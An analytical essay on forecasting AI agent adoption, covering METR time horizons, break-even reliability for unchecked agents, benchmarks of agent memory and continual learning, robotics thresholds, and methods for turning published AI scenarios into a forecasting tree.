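The two methods diverge even more at 99% reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's logistic curve, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, implies about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to faulty tasks.

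### Success on real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and they rarely require the agent to deal with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including the use of ordinary computer programs. Time horizons grew similarly in those fields but differed greatly in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

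OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded without human help in the work of the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

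Agents did fairly well in the categories closest to office work, succeeding at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes are especially harmful to a company that has stopped checking agents' work.

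These results fall far short of METR's 12 to 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Other forecasters have extrapolated 80% horizons from a general index of AI ability, which he finds are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

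Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure time. A specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people in METR's timings, so a two-hour METR task and a twelve-minute OpenAI task could be the same piece of work. If the full factor of ten applies, messier work and errors in the extrapolation would account for the remaining gap of three or four times. Naam's argument is therefore a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of a company's own work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

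Naam also argues that agents are improving much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures support him at 80% reliability but less clearly at 50%. If we place the two groups of tasks at three and six hours and fit METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 21 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17.

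This calculation is crude because it uses two points for each month, and the 80% horizons lie far below both. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. On METR's own tasks, the 80% horizon did eventually jump, to about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that reliability will rise as fast as the headline horizon.

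### A capability gate for companies

A reliability gate needs to specify the type of task, its length, the required success rate, and the cost of an undetected error. The required success rate depends on that cost, because a company can tolerate fewer errors when each one costs more.

Consider the agent that chases unpaid invoices. Suppose that one overdue account takes a clerk 20 minutes and costs the company $15, while the agent costs $1. Suppose also that an undetected error, such as a threatening letter to a good customer who has already paid, costs $1,400 on average. The agent saves $14 on each case, so it breaks even when it makes one undetected error in every 100 cases. All these figures are illustrative, and they give the following gate:

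*Agents can take a single overdue account from the ledger to the right outcome, a task of about 20 minutes for a clerk, and get at least 99% of cases right with nobody checking, where an undetected error costs about $1,400.*

The required success rate drops sharply if the company can catch errors before they do harm. In the last three rows below, a clerk redoes each case with a caught error, at $15 per case.

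| How the company catches errors | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 99% |
| Automatic checks catch nine errors in ten | 91% |
| A clerk reviews every case for $10 and catches every error | 73% |
| Every error is obvious at once | 7% |

*All figures illustrative.*

An agent that fails half the time can be well worth using when its failures are obvious and do little harm, as when a program doesn't run, but it would do serious damage if it sent letters unchecked. METR's 50% success threshold is convenient for comparing models because estimating performance at that level takes fewer tasks than at 99%, but it isn't a standard for safe use.

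Clerks make mistakes too, and a fair comparison should count them. If clerks made an undetected error in 1% of cases, the break-even rate for an unchecked agent would fall from 99% to 98%. However, the agent's errors may be more alike. A clerk who misreads a discount does so once, whereas an agent that misunderstands the discount rule may repeat the mistake on every account the rule covers. A company that would struggle to absorb hundreds of errors at once should require a rate above break-even.

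The company also has to test the agent on its own cases. If the agent succeeds in all six of six attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. To show a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the company needs 299 correct cases in a row, drawn at random from the work the agent will do. It must test again whenever the model or instructions change. This is practical for overdue accounts, which arrive by the hundred, but much harder for a task that comes up four times a year.

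Different levels of adoption therefore require different levels of reliability. The scenario tree forecasts the share of large organisations in McKinsey's survey that are at least scaling agents in one function. An organisation counts even if a clerk approves every reminder, so a success rate of around 73% might be enough given the costs in this example. Letting the agent send reminders on its own requires a rate closer to 99%, or much better automatic checks. If headline time horizons keep growing while reliability lags, we should expect more companies to use agents under supervision, with far fewer letting them act alone.

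## Thresholds for memory and for robotics

METR's time horizons describe an agent that works like a new hire. A person in that position learns the customers and the company's habits and needs much less help after a few months. Most agents don't improve this way, because the model behind them stops learning when its developer finishes training it. Hobbs and colleagues list continual learning and physical tasks among the areas where AI still lags behind people. An agent that looks after a customer for a year must therefore pass a further capability gate for memory, and one that picks goods in a warehouse must pass one for robotics.

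### How an agent can remember

An agent's context window is the text its model can use at once, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. A model can learn a new rule from a few examples in that window without changing its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to amnesia, because the model loses everything it learns this way when the conversation ends.

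A longer context window postpones the problem. If an agent reads and writes 30,000 tokens per working day (an illustrative figure), it fills a one-million-token window in about 33 working days and a 15-million-token window in 500. By then the window also contains every failed attempt and outdated price list, and the model has to find the relevant line among them.

Agents can also write notes to a file or database and look them up later. Notes can grow without limit, but the agent has to judge while writing what will matter in four months, and then find the note when it's needed. It can also write down the wrong lesson. In a game from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent wrote itself a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Some models also apply notes where they don't belong.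 *When Memories Get Good* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 tends to treat any note at the start of its context as important and brings it up in unrelated conversations.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new material, puts the knowledge into the model's weights. The same weights hold everything else the model knows, so new training can damage old skills. Researchers showed this in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). Fine-tuning is also poor at exact details, which is a problem for an accounts department that depends on exact numbers. Researchers at Georgia Tech used a new method to teach models about invented events set in 2030 to 2035. One model answered 74% of questions correctly, against 63% with one of the best rival methods, Inc. Russia reports. But the updated models sometimes got exact numbers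 wrong, such as the wind speed of a storm, and looking these up in a database still worked better.

An agent that kept getting better at its job through its notes alone would count as a continual learner, because the term covers any lasting gain in knowledge or skill from use. Researchers can measure whether today's agents do this.

### Tests of learning from experience

Tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure recall by having a model answer questions about long conversation histories. But an agent may recall a correction perfectly and still not act on it. Researchers have since turned to tests of whether agents improve with experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five such tests from 2025 and 2026.

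*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents series of related problems in six fields. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. Once the agent has worked out these conventions, it can answer later questions with fewer look-ups. Halfway through, the benchmark renames the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

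A strong model might score well on such problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every problem, and calculated:

gain = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

Here r is the average score and r_max is the highest possible score. A gain of 100% would mean that experience had closed the whole gap between a fresh start and a perfect score. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, reached 25.4%. The same model reached 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Systems that relied on plain context also gave too much weight to the most recent problems.

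Asawa and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context and, at about the same cost, 20.2% with Mem0, which extracts facts at each step and retrieves the most relevant ones. The series were also only tens of problems long, which favours plain context because most of the history probably still fits in the window. That would not be true of a job lasting months. They also tested no method that updates a model's weights.

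Newer models do better on short problems. Li and colleagues invented 20 text games with strange hidden rules, so that agents could not rely on their models' training data. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average peak score of 80.1. The top human result was 84.3, but the researchers had picked it by its peak score, and the top five human results averaged 75.1. Over all attempts, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 against 53.5 for the top human result, and it improved slightly more between its first attempts and its last.

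The older Claude Opus 5 improved by 21 points when it could keep files and decide when to consult them, but did not improve when it lost its record between attempts. Good notes can therefore make a large difference, at least in a world small enough to explore in ten attempts.

Office work is harder to test this way. For the *Continual Learning Exam*, more than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, the agent first works out which bug fixes a chip needs, later adapts and tests one of them, and finally writes up the faults for customers. To reach the next assignment, the agent must meet every one of about 27 criteria on the current one. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each assignment.

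The 23.3% could occur without any forgetting. An agent with a perfect memory that passed any assignment three times in four would finish five in a row 24% of the time (0.75^5) and pass about 46% of all assignments. Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones it reached, which is not a steady decline. Measuring how much memory contributes would require wiping the agent's notes before each task and comparing the results, which the *Continual Learning Exam* paper suggests as a separate experiment.

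Better memory would also leave many failures in place. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test in which an agent serves simulated bank customers without the bank's rules in its instructions. Leading models succeeded about 25% of the time. When researchers put the necessary documents into the prompt, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time. Perfect recall of those documents would thus have prevented about a fifth of the failures. A company whose agent keeps making mistakes should check whether it still fails when given the right documents before paying for a memory system.

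### Are longer contexts and better notes enough?

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that large American companies were holding back from AI because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his own production work. He considered the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck and did not expect anyone to remove it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

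With 2026 nearly over, the evidence partly supports both sides. The game results show that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules about as well as good human players, using only text it has saved. That favours Amodei's view and the prediction in *When Memories Get Good* that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But ten rounds of a game are very different from six months of work in a purchasing department. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis still listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. But by October he expected human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, so he evidently expects these problems to be solved soon.

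The best argument for a new method is that people can't write down everything they know. A note can record that a customer always pays on the last Friday of the month, but it is much harder to record how an experienced clerk can tell which excuses are true. The start-up Devotion AI Labs argues that much of a company's know-how is in the heads of a few experts and never reaches the model, so staff have to guide the model repeatedly, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). Devotion sells a remedy, so its argument calls for some caution. Yet its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, sees the problem mainly as one of how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily as a limit of the models.

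Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Khurram Javed want a more radical change. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they have founded a company to build such agents and say that their algorithm can solve catastrophic forgetting.

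Developers could also retrain their models more often. They already build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or to make financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objects that these exercises would be pointless if a humanlike learner were close. He may be right, but a company can still benefit from them. A developer will build an exercise for Excel because millions of customers use it. It is unlikely to build one for the way a single wholesaler handles returns, so the wholesaler would have to rely on notes or fine-tune its own model.

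Methods that let a model change its own weights are at an early stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which a model edited some of its weights and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That was the best of several sessions, and the gains did not accumulate because each session started from the original weights. The newspaper found no independent replication.

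Even a method that worked would be difficult for companies to use, because they have to retest an agent whenever its model changes. An agent that changed its weights every night would need a new test every morning. Notes cause a milder version of this problem, but staff can read them and delete bad ones. Longer contexts and notes will probably be good enough, and easier to control, for work whose rules people can write down, but nobody has yet shown that they are good enough for work that rests on unwritten judgement.

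### A gate for memory

A memory gate should measure what an agent has gained from working at a company, separately from how good its model was to begin with. Comparing the agent with a fresh copy of itself does this:

*After six months on one company's work, the agent makes at most half as many errors as a fresh copy of the same agent with the same written manual. It also still follows at least 95% of the corrections that staff gave it in its first month and have not withdrawn.*

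Both thresholds are illustrative. If the fresh copy gets 90% of cases right, the experienced agent has to get 95% right. On the measure Asawa and colleagues use, halving the errors is a 50% gain, about twice the best result they found. Without the requirement about old corrections, an agent could pass by learning last month's lessons and forgetting the first month's. If the supplier installs a better model halfway through, both copies get it, so the experienced agent gets no credit for the upgrade.

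### How robot models work, and what limits them

A traditional factory robot repeats a movement that an engineer has programmed, and it may fail if a part is a few centimetres out of place. Newer robots use vision-language-action models. These take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cups in the crate", and produce the next short movement, including how far to turn each joint and whether to close the gripper. After each movement, the model uses new camera images to produce the next one. Developers typically start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, which can already recognise a cup, and then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks.

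Those recordings are scarce. The text that trained language models already existed, whereas someone has to produce robot data in real time. For illustration, 100 operators each recording 1,000 hours a year would produce 100,000 hours, some of little use for a robot with a different hand. Videos of people at work are plentiful, but they don't show how hard a person is gripping. Simulated data costs little to produce, but a simulated box slides and tips slightly differently from a real one.

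Robots also struggle to transfer what they have learned to new places. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a robot can practise in one setting for millions of steps and still face unfamiliar conditions when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. Wang and her colleagues at New York University are trying to fix this with a system that uses a world model to predict the result of each possible action and responds, while planning, when those predictions don't match reality. This is a small-scale form of continual learning, so progress on memory could also help robots.

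Long sequences are difficult for robots because errors add up, as they do in software. A software agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but many physical errors, such as breaking a glass, are permanent. Dropping an item may also leave the robot in a situation missing from its training recordings, which makes a second mistake more likely. A success rate measured in the developer's own laboratory is therefore a poor guide to performance in a customer's warehouse. The buyer needs the success rate over a full shift, in buildings and with objects that the robot has never seen.

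### Time horizons outside software

METR compared progress across fields in July 2025, using existing tests and public scores. Models then had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, contest mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The fields also differed in speed:

| Field | How METR set the length of a task | Doubling time |
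|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics, science questions | Timed attempts by people, or estimates | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | Human demonstrations or recorded attempts | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's software | Driving time, estimated from distance | About 20 months |

METR also included a simulated robot arm and found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. The estimates are rough because many of the tests lacked proper human timings.

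AI systems can plan a computer task well and still fail to carry it out. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people succeeded on about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld test, taking a median of under two minutes, while the best systems of the day succeeded on a little over 40%. In an early sample of failures, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after a sound plan. Robots have the same problem in three dimensions, with objects that move.

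For driving, METR counted an hour without a disengagement (the driver having to take over) as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant rate, as failures do in Ord's model, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 times the average time between them. An average of 100 minutes between disengagements gives a 50% horizon of 69 minutes, but a 99% horizon of only one minute. Doubling every 20 months, the 99% horizon would take more than 11 years to reach two hours.

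The Tesla data come from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, long before self-driving cars earned significant revenue. At the 30 miles an hour that METR assumes for city driving, 1,000 miles take 33 hours, which would mean a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. METR is unsure how to interpret Waymo's claim, but if it is even roughly right, a horizon of a day was far too short for commercial driving, where a rare failure can kill someone.

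METR's tracker still used this comparison in September 2026. Even in Hobbs and colleagues' fastest scenario, where AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030, robots still largely lag behind people that year in roles they weren't specifically developed for, though they handle complex work in many industries. We should therefore expect robots built for one job, such as driving or picking goods, to spread well before general-purpose ones.

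### A gate for robotics

Whether a robot pays for itself depends largely on how often it needs help. Suppose a picking robot handles 300 items an hour, and each failure takes a person four minutes to sort out. At a success rate of 99%, the robot needs help three times an hour, or 12 minutes in total, so one person can look after at most five robots. At 99.9%, one person can look after 50. These figures are illustrative, as are the thresholds in the gate:

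*In a building where it has never worked, with goods that were absent from its training data, the robot picks mixed items for an eight-hour shift at half a person's speed or better, and needs help with at most one item in 1,000.*

A robot that works at half a person's speed can still be worthwhile, because it can work more than one shift. Injuries need a separate and much stricter limit, since no saving on wages makes up for them.

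### Which uses need which gate

| | No robot needed | Robot needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules are enough | Chasing unpaid invoices, checking expense claims, answering routine questions | Picking mixed goods, cleaning offices |
| The job depends on months of experience | Managing a large customer account, negotiating with regular suppliers | Maintaining an old factory, caring for residents of a nursing home |

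An agent that chases unpaid invoices doesn't depend on either the memory or the robotics threshold, as long as staff can write the rules down and the ledger holds each account's history, but it still has to be reliable. A picking robot needs little memory, because each item is a new case. An account manager has to remember what a customer complained about in spring and what resolved the complaint. A maintenance technician needs manual skill and also has to remember details such as which pump leaks after a cold night.

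Nearly every large organisation has some work in the top left cell of the table, so the McKinsey figure that the tree forecasts could become very high even if agents never pass either gate. The gates would affect how much of a company's work agents can take over, and a company should add them to its own tree according to the work it does. A law firm can leave robotics out, while a logistics company might put it at the first fork. Hobbs and colleagues describe each shortfall as a separate variation on continued progress, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". A forecaster who includes both gates shouldn't treat them as independent, because an agent that could adapt quickly to a new company would probably also adapt better to a new building.

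## Turning uncertainties into a small set of scenarios

By any given date, AI will either have passed the capability gates for reliability, memory and robotics or not, and adoption could still go several ways in each case. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each make 1,024 possible futures, which is too many to plan for. Forecasters commonly narrow them down by crossing two uncertainties to make four scenarios, listing many combinations and removing the inconsistent ones, or writing out one future in detail.

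### Three ways to build scenarios

To build scenarios from two axes, a forecaster picks the two uncertainties that matter most to the outcome and defines opposite extremes for each. For agents, the uncertainties might be whether the best systems keep improving and whether companies let agents act without approval. Combining the extremes gives four scenarios. A team can do this in an afternoon, and managers can remember the result.

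The two-axis method works poorly when a third factor matters as much as the two on the axes, or when those two are correlated. For example, if companies delegate work mainly because agents have improved, they are very unlikely to delegate everything while agents stall, but the team still has to write a scenario for that combination.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses two axes only to present its results. It sorts five scenarios by whether AI improves quickly through automated research or gradually, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. The two options on each axis give only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share one, and some other factor must distinguish them.

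Morphological analysis keeps more factors. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used it in 2023 and describes the process in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). With help from more than 70 experts, the office listed 27 sources of uncertainty and sorted them into five groups: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It defined two extreme outcomes for each group, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that were especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.

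Testing pairs of outcomes instead of full combinations saves work when there are many factors. Nine factors with two outcomes each have 144 pairs and 512 combinations, and ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations. With only five factors, there are more pairs (40) than combinations (32). CFG started with 25 factors, kept the nine that were most independent of each other, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether agents can reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs. After ruling out inconsistent pairs and triplets, CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types.

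Morphological analysis is weakest in its definitions. At the high end of GO-Science's capability axis, AI acts without human input, works in the physical world and improves itself. Software agents that do excellent office work but can't control a robot fit neither end. GO-Science called its axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and put the detail back when it wrote the scenario stories.

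A loose definition can also change which combinations survive. CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but describes the same factor as a lead of at least a year when explaining why it struck out one combination. That combination also includes a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, which an American developer could be only under the second definition.

A forecaster can also follow a single future in detail. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, is a well-known example. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an earlier one, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. CFG describes it as one detailed timeline of growing computing power, better algorithms and institutional incentives. Writing a story like this forces the author to decide what happens when, so it can include delays that a grid of extremes can't show. In Plateau, one of CFG's scenarios, money for new data centres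 becomes scarce by early 2026, but the largest models keep growing until the middle of the year because developers had already paid for the data centres they needed.

Each event added to a story makes it more vivid but less likely. For illustration, if a story contains ten events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. The dates in a scenario also prove wrong quickly. In CFG's Plateau scenario, finished in April 2025, AI's abilities level off by late 2026. But METR's longest time horizon rose during 2026 from about five hours to at least 16.

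A single story can therefore supply one path through a tree, but it does not describe the others. It may be most useful at the start, as a source of factors. CFG took ideas for its list of factors from Kokotajlo's story, including the availability of computing power.

### The British revision of 2026

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published a new set of five scenarios. It largely kept its earlier uncertainties, added job losses as a sixth, and replaced the two extremes for each uncertainty with a scale from 1 to 5.

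| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office defines only the two ends of each scale, so one reader could score a future 2 and another could score it 3. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than today's. Even an adoption score of 1 means widespread use, but concentrated in certain tasks and sectors, with tight limits on what AI may do alone. An adoption score of 5 means companies use AI throughout the business and give it considerable access and autonomy.

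Capability takes only three values, which match three paths in an annex to the study. We can compare these paths with the three capability gates:

| Path to 2030 | Long tasks | Memory | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown (score 1) | Days of human work, where results are easy to check | Basic learning on the job, but new skills don't last well | Repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories |
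| Continuation (score 3) | A month or longer | Stored knowledge and fairly regular automatic retraining | Some tasks in changing surroundings, mostly in industry |
| Take-off (score 5) | Any length | Continuous learning | Complex tasks in many industries |

AI keeps improving on all three paths. Even the slowdown begins only after 2028, so a forecaster who treated this set as the full range would have no plateau branch. The three abilities also rise together, so no path leads to an agent that can finish a month-long project but can't retain what it learned.

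### Similar AI, different adoption

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have nearly the same AI in 2030, although progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run into limits on computing power, data and current model designs. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power. The main difference for a company is adoption, which scores 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier.

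In the Slow Burn scenario, companies often restrict AI's access and autonomy because of legal liability, because AI is not fully reliable, and because they are slow to adapt. Considerable public opposition deters some of them from using it. In the Open Frontier scenario, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with closed ones. Companies can cheaply adapt them to their own work, and start-ups disrupt established markets by doing so. Technology, finance and professional services firms race to integrate AI more deeply, even though the systems are less secure than in Slow Burn.

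Low prices alone can't explain the gap, because AI is affordable in both scenarios. But companies in Open Frontier can more easily adapt models themselves, face more pressure from rivals, and meet less public hostility. The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how much each of these contributes, so the two-point gap is a judgement. Still, it gives forecasters a reason to put an adoption fork after a slowdown. One possible signpost is whether open-weight models are catching up.

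The adoption score doesn't convert directly into the McKinsey figure that the tree forecasts. Even in Slow Burn, many office workers manage several agents throughout the day, and an organisation where this is routine would probably count as scaling agents. A score of 1 could therefore coincide with a high McKinsey figure.

The score also combines how widely companies use AI with how much autonomy they give it, while the ladder of adoption treats them separately. Open Frontier scores 3 because use is concentrated in a few sectors, although AI in those sectors often has considerable autonomy. Augmented Growth scores 4 because AI has transformed businesses and services, but people are still involved in most tasks and limit what agents may do.

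Adoption never scores below 4 in the three scenarios with more capable AI. The office generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this. The British set therefore has no scenario for the branch where agents improve but companies hold back.

### When one ability lags or leads

Hobbs and colleagues built the OECD scenarios around a single question, how fast AI progresses. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each one, they describe the AI of 2030 on nine scales, where a score of 5 is roughly human level. One scale covers metacognition, the ability to evaluate one's own reasoning and judge how confident to be.

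| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
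| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and because they are whole numbers, they are too coarse to show some improvements. In the scenario where progress slows, for example, AI gets better at storing and finding key facts, but its memory score stays at 3. A company could notice that improvement long before the score changed. The paper also extrapolates the length of the tasks AI could complete in each scenario.

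The four scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative speeds. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add two variants to each, most of which let some abilities lead or lag. Four of them bear directly on the gates for agents:

| Variant | Main scenario | Scores that change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple AI Agents | Progress Stalls | Metacognition 2 → 3 |
| Simple Robots | Progress Slows | Physical manipulation 2 → 3, robotic intelligence 2 → 3 |
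| Forgetful AI | Progress Continues | Knowledge, learning and memory 4 → 3, problem solving 4 → 3, social interaction 3 → 2 |
| Digital-Only AI | Progress Continues | Physical manipulation 3 → 2, robotic intelligence 3 → 2, vision 4 → 3 |

In the Simple AI Agents scenario, general progress largely stalls, but developers succeed in training models to monitor their own work. Agents can then do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and harder ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software. A forecaster who assumes low adoption on the plateau branch therefore has to justify it.

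A forecaster can't always change one score without changing others. In the Forgetful AI scenario, poor memory also weakens problem solving that depends on context, and it weakens social interaction because maintaining a relationship requires remembering the other person. The Simple Robots scenario would mainly matter to companies that do physical work, since these robots can carry out multi-step tasks despite clutter or changing light.

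CFG's five scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and focus more on who controls the technology. In Plateau, general-purpose agents remain unreliable, but accountants use specialised ones every day to reconcile financial statements, and smaller models can run on a company's own machines. In Big AI, specialised agents transform sectors under human oversight, and a few firms control the market. A company might get more from its agents in Big AI than in Plateau, but it would also depend more on its supplier.

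CFG and the OECD leave forecasters more to work out about adoption than the British study does. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid technical progress alongside slow public adoption. CFG left rapid adoption out of its nine factors because it thought adoption largely resulted from AI's abilities, competition between developers and the state of safeguards. That is reasonable in a study of AI policy, but a company's scenario tree has to forecast adoption directly.

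### A small consistency table

We can now combine the three gates with adoption. Each factor needs states that cover every possibility without overlapping, and a forecaster has to judge them all at the same date, here the middle of 2030. The states and cut-offs below are illustrative:

- Long-task reliability: agents can or can't do half-day office jobs well enough to save money with nobody checking each case.
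- Memory: agents pass or fail the memory gate.
- Robotics: robots pass or fail the robotics gate.
- Adoption: it is narrow if fewer than 70% of large organisations are scaling agents. If at least 70% are, it is delegated when more than half of those let agents finish half-day jobs alone, and supervised otherwise.

These states make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Most pairs of states are clearly compatible, and the table covers those that look doubtful.

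| Pair | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable on long jobs, delegated adoption | Strike out | Many large organisations would be losing money on agents' errors |
| Reliable on long jobs, narrow adoption | Keep | Companies may hold back because of liability, cost or staff |
| Unreliable on long jobs, memory gate passed | Keep | An agent can halve its errors and still make too many |
| Unreliable on long jobs, robotics gate passed | Keep | A picking robot does many short tasks |
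| Memory gate failed, delegated adoption | Keep | Much office work follows written rules |
| Memory gate failed, robotics gate passed | Keep | Each item a robot picks is a new case |

Only one pair fails. It occurs in four combinations, one for each mix of memory and robotics, so 20 remain.

The forecaster can reduce these further by merging them. For a company whose office work follows written rules, memory and robotics make little difference, so it can combine the futures that differ only in those two factors. That leaves five scenarios:

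1. Agents are unreliable on long jobs, and adoption is narrow.
2. Agents are unreliable on long jobs, but adoption is wide and supervised.
3. Agents are reliable on long jobs, but adoption is narrow.
4. Agents are reliable on long jobs, and adoption is wide but supervised.
5. Agents are reliable on long jobs, and companies delegate the work.

A logistics company would keep robotics as a separate factor and have ten scenarios.

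Merging scenarios still covers every future, but deleting one assigns it a probability of zero. The combination in the table is unlikely but possible, because many companies could delegate too early and take a year to notice their losses. A forecaster who wants to attach probabilities should restore it as a sixth branch with a small probability.

### From a set of scenarios to a tree

The branches of a scenario tree must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every possible future belongs to exactly one branch. Published scenario sets rarely meet both conditions because their makers choose scenarios for another purpose. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to focus on futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which preparation is inadequate.

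Britain's Department of Health and Social Care used the 2026 scenarios in this way. According to the Government Office for Science, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a health policy, but a forecasting tree with only those three branches would give slow progress zero probability. CFG likewise left out a future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered that future unlikely.

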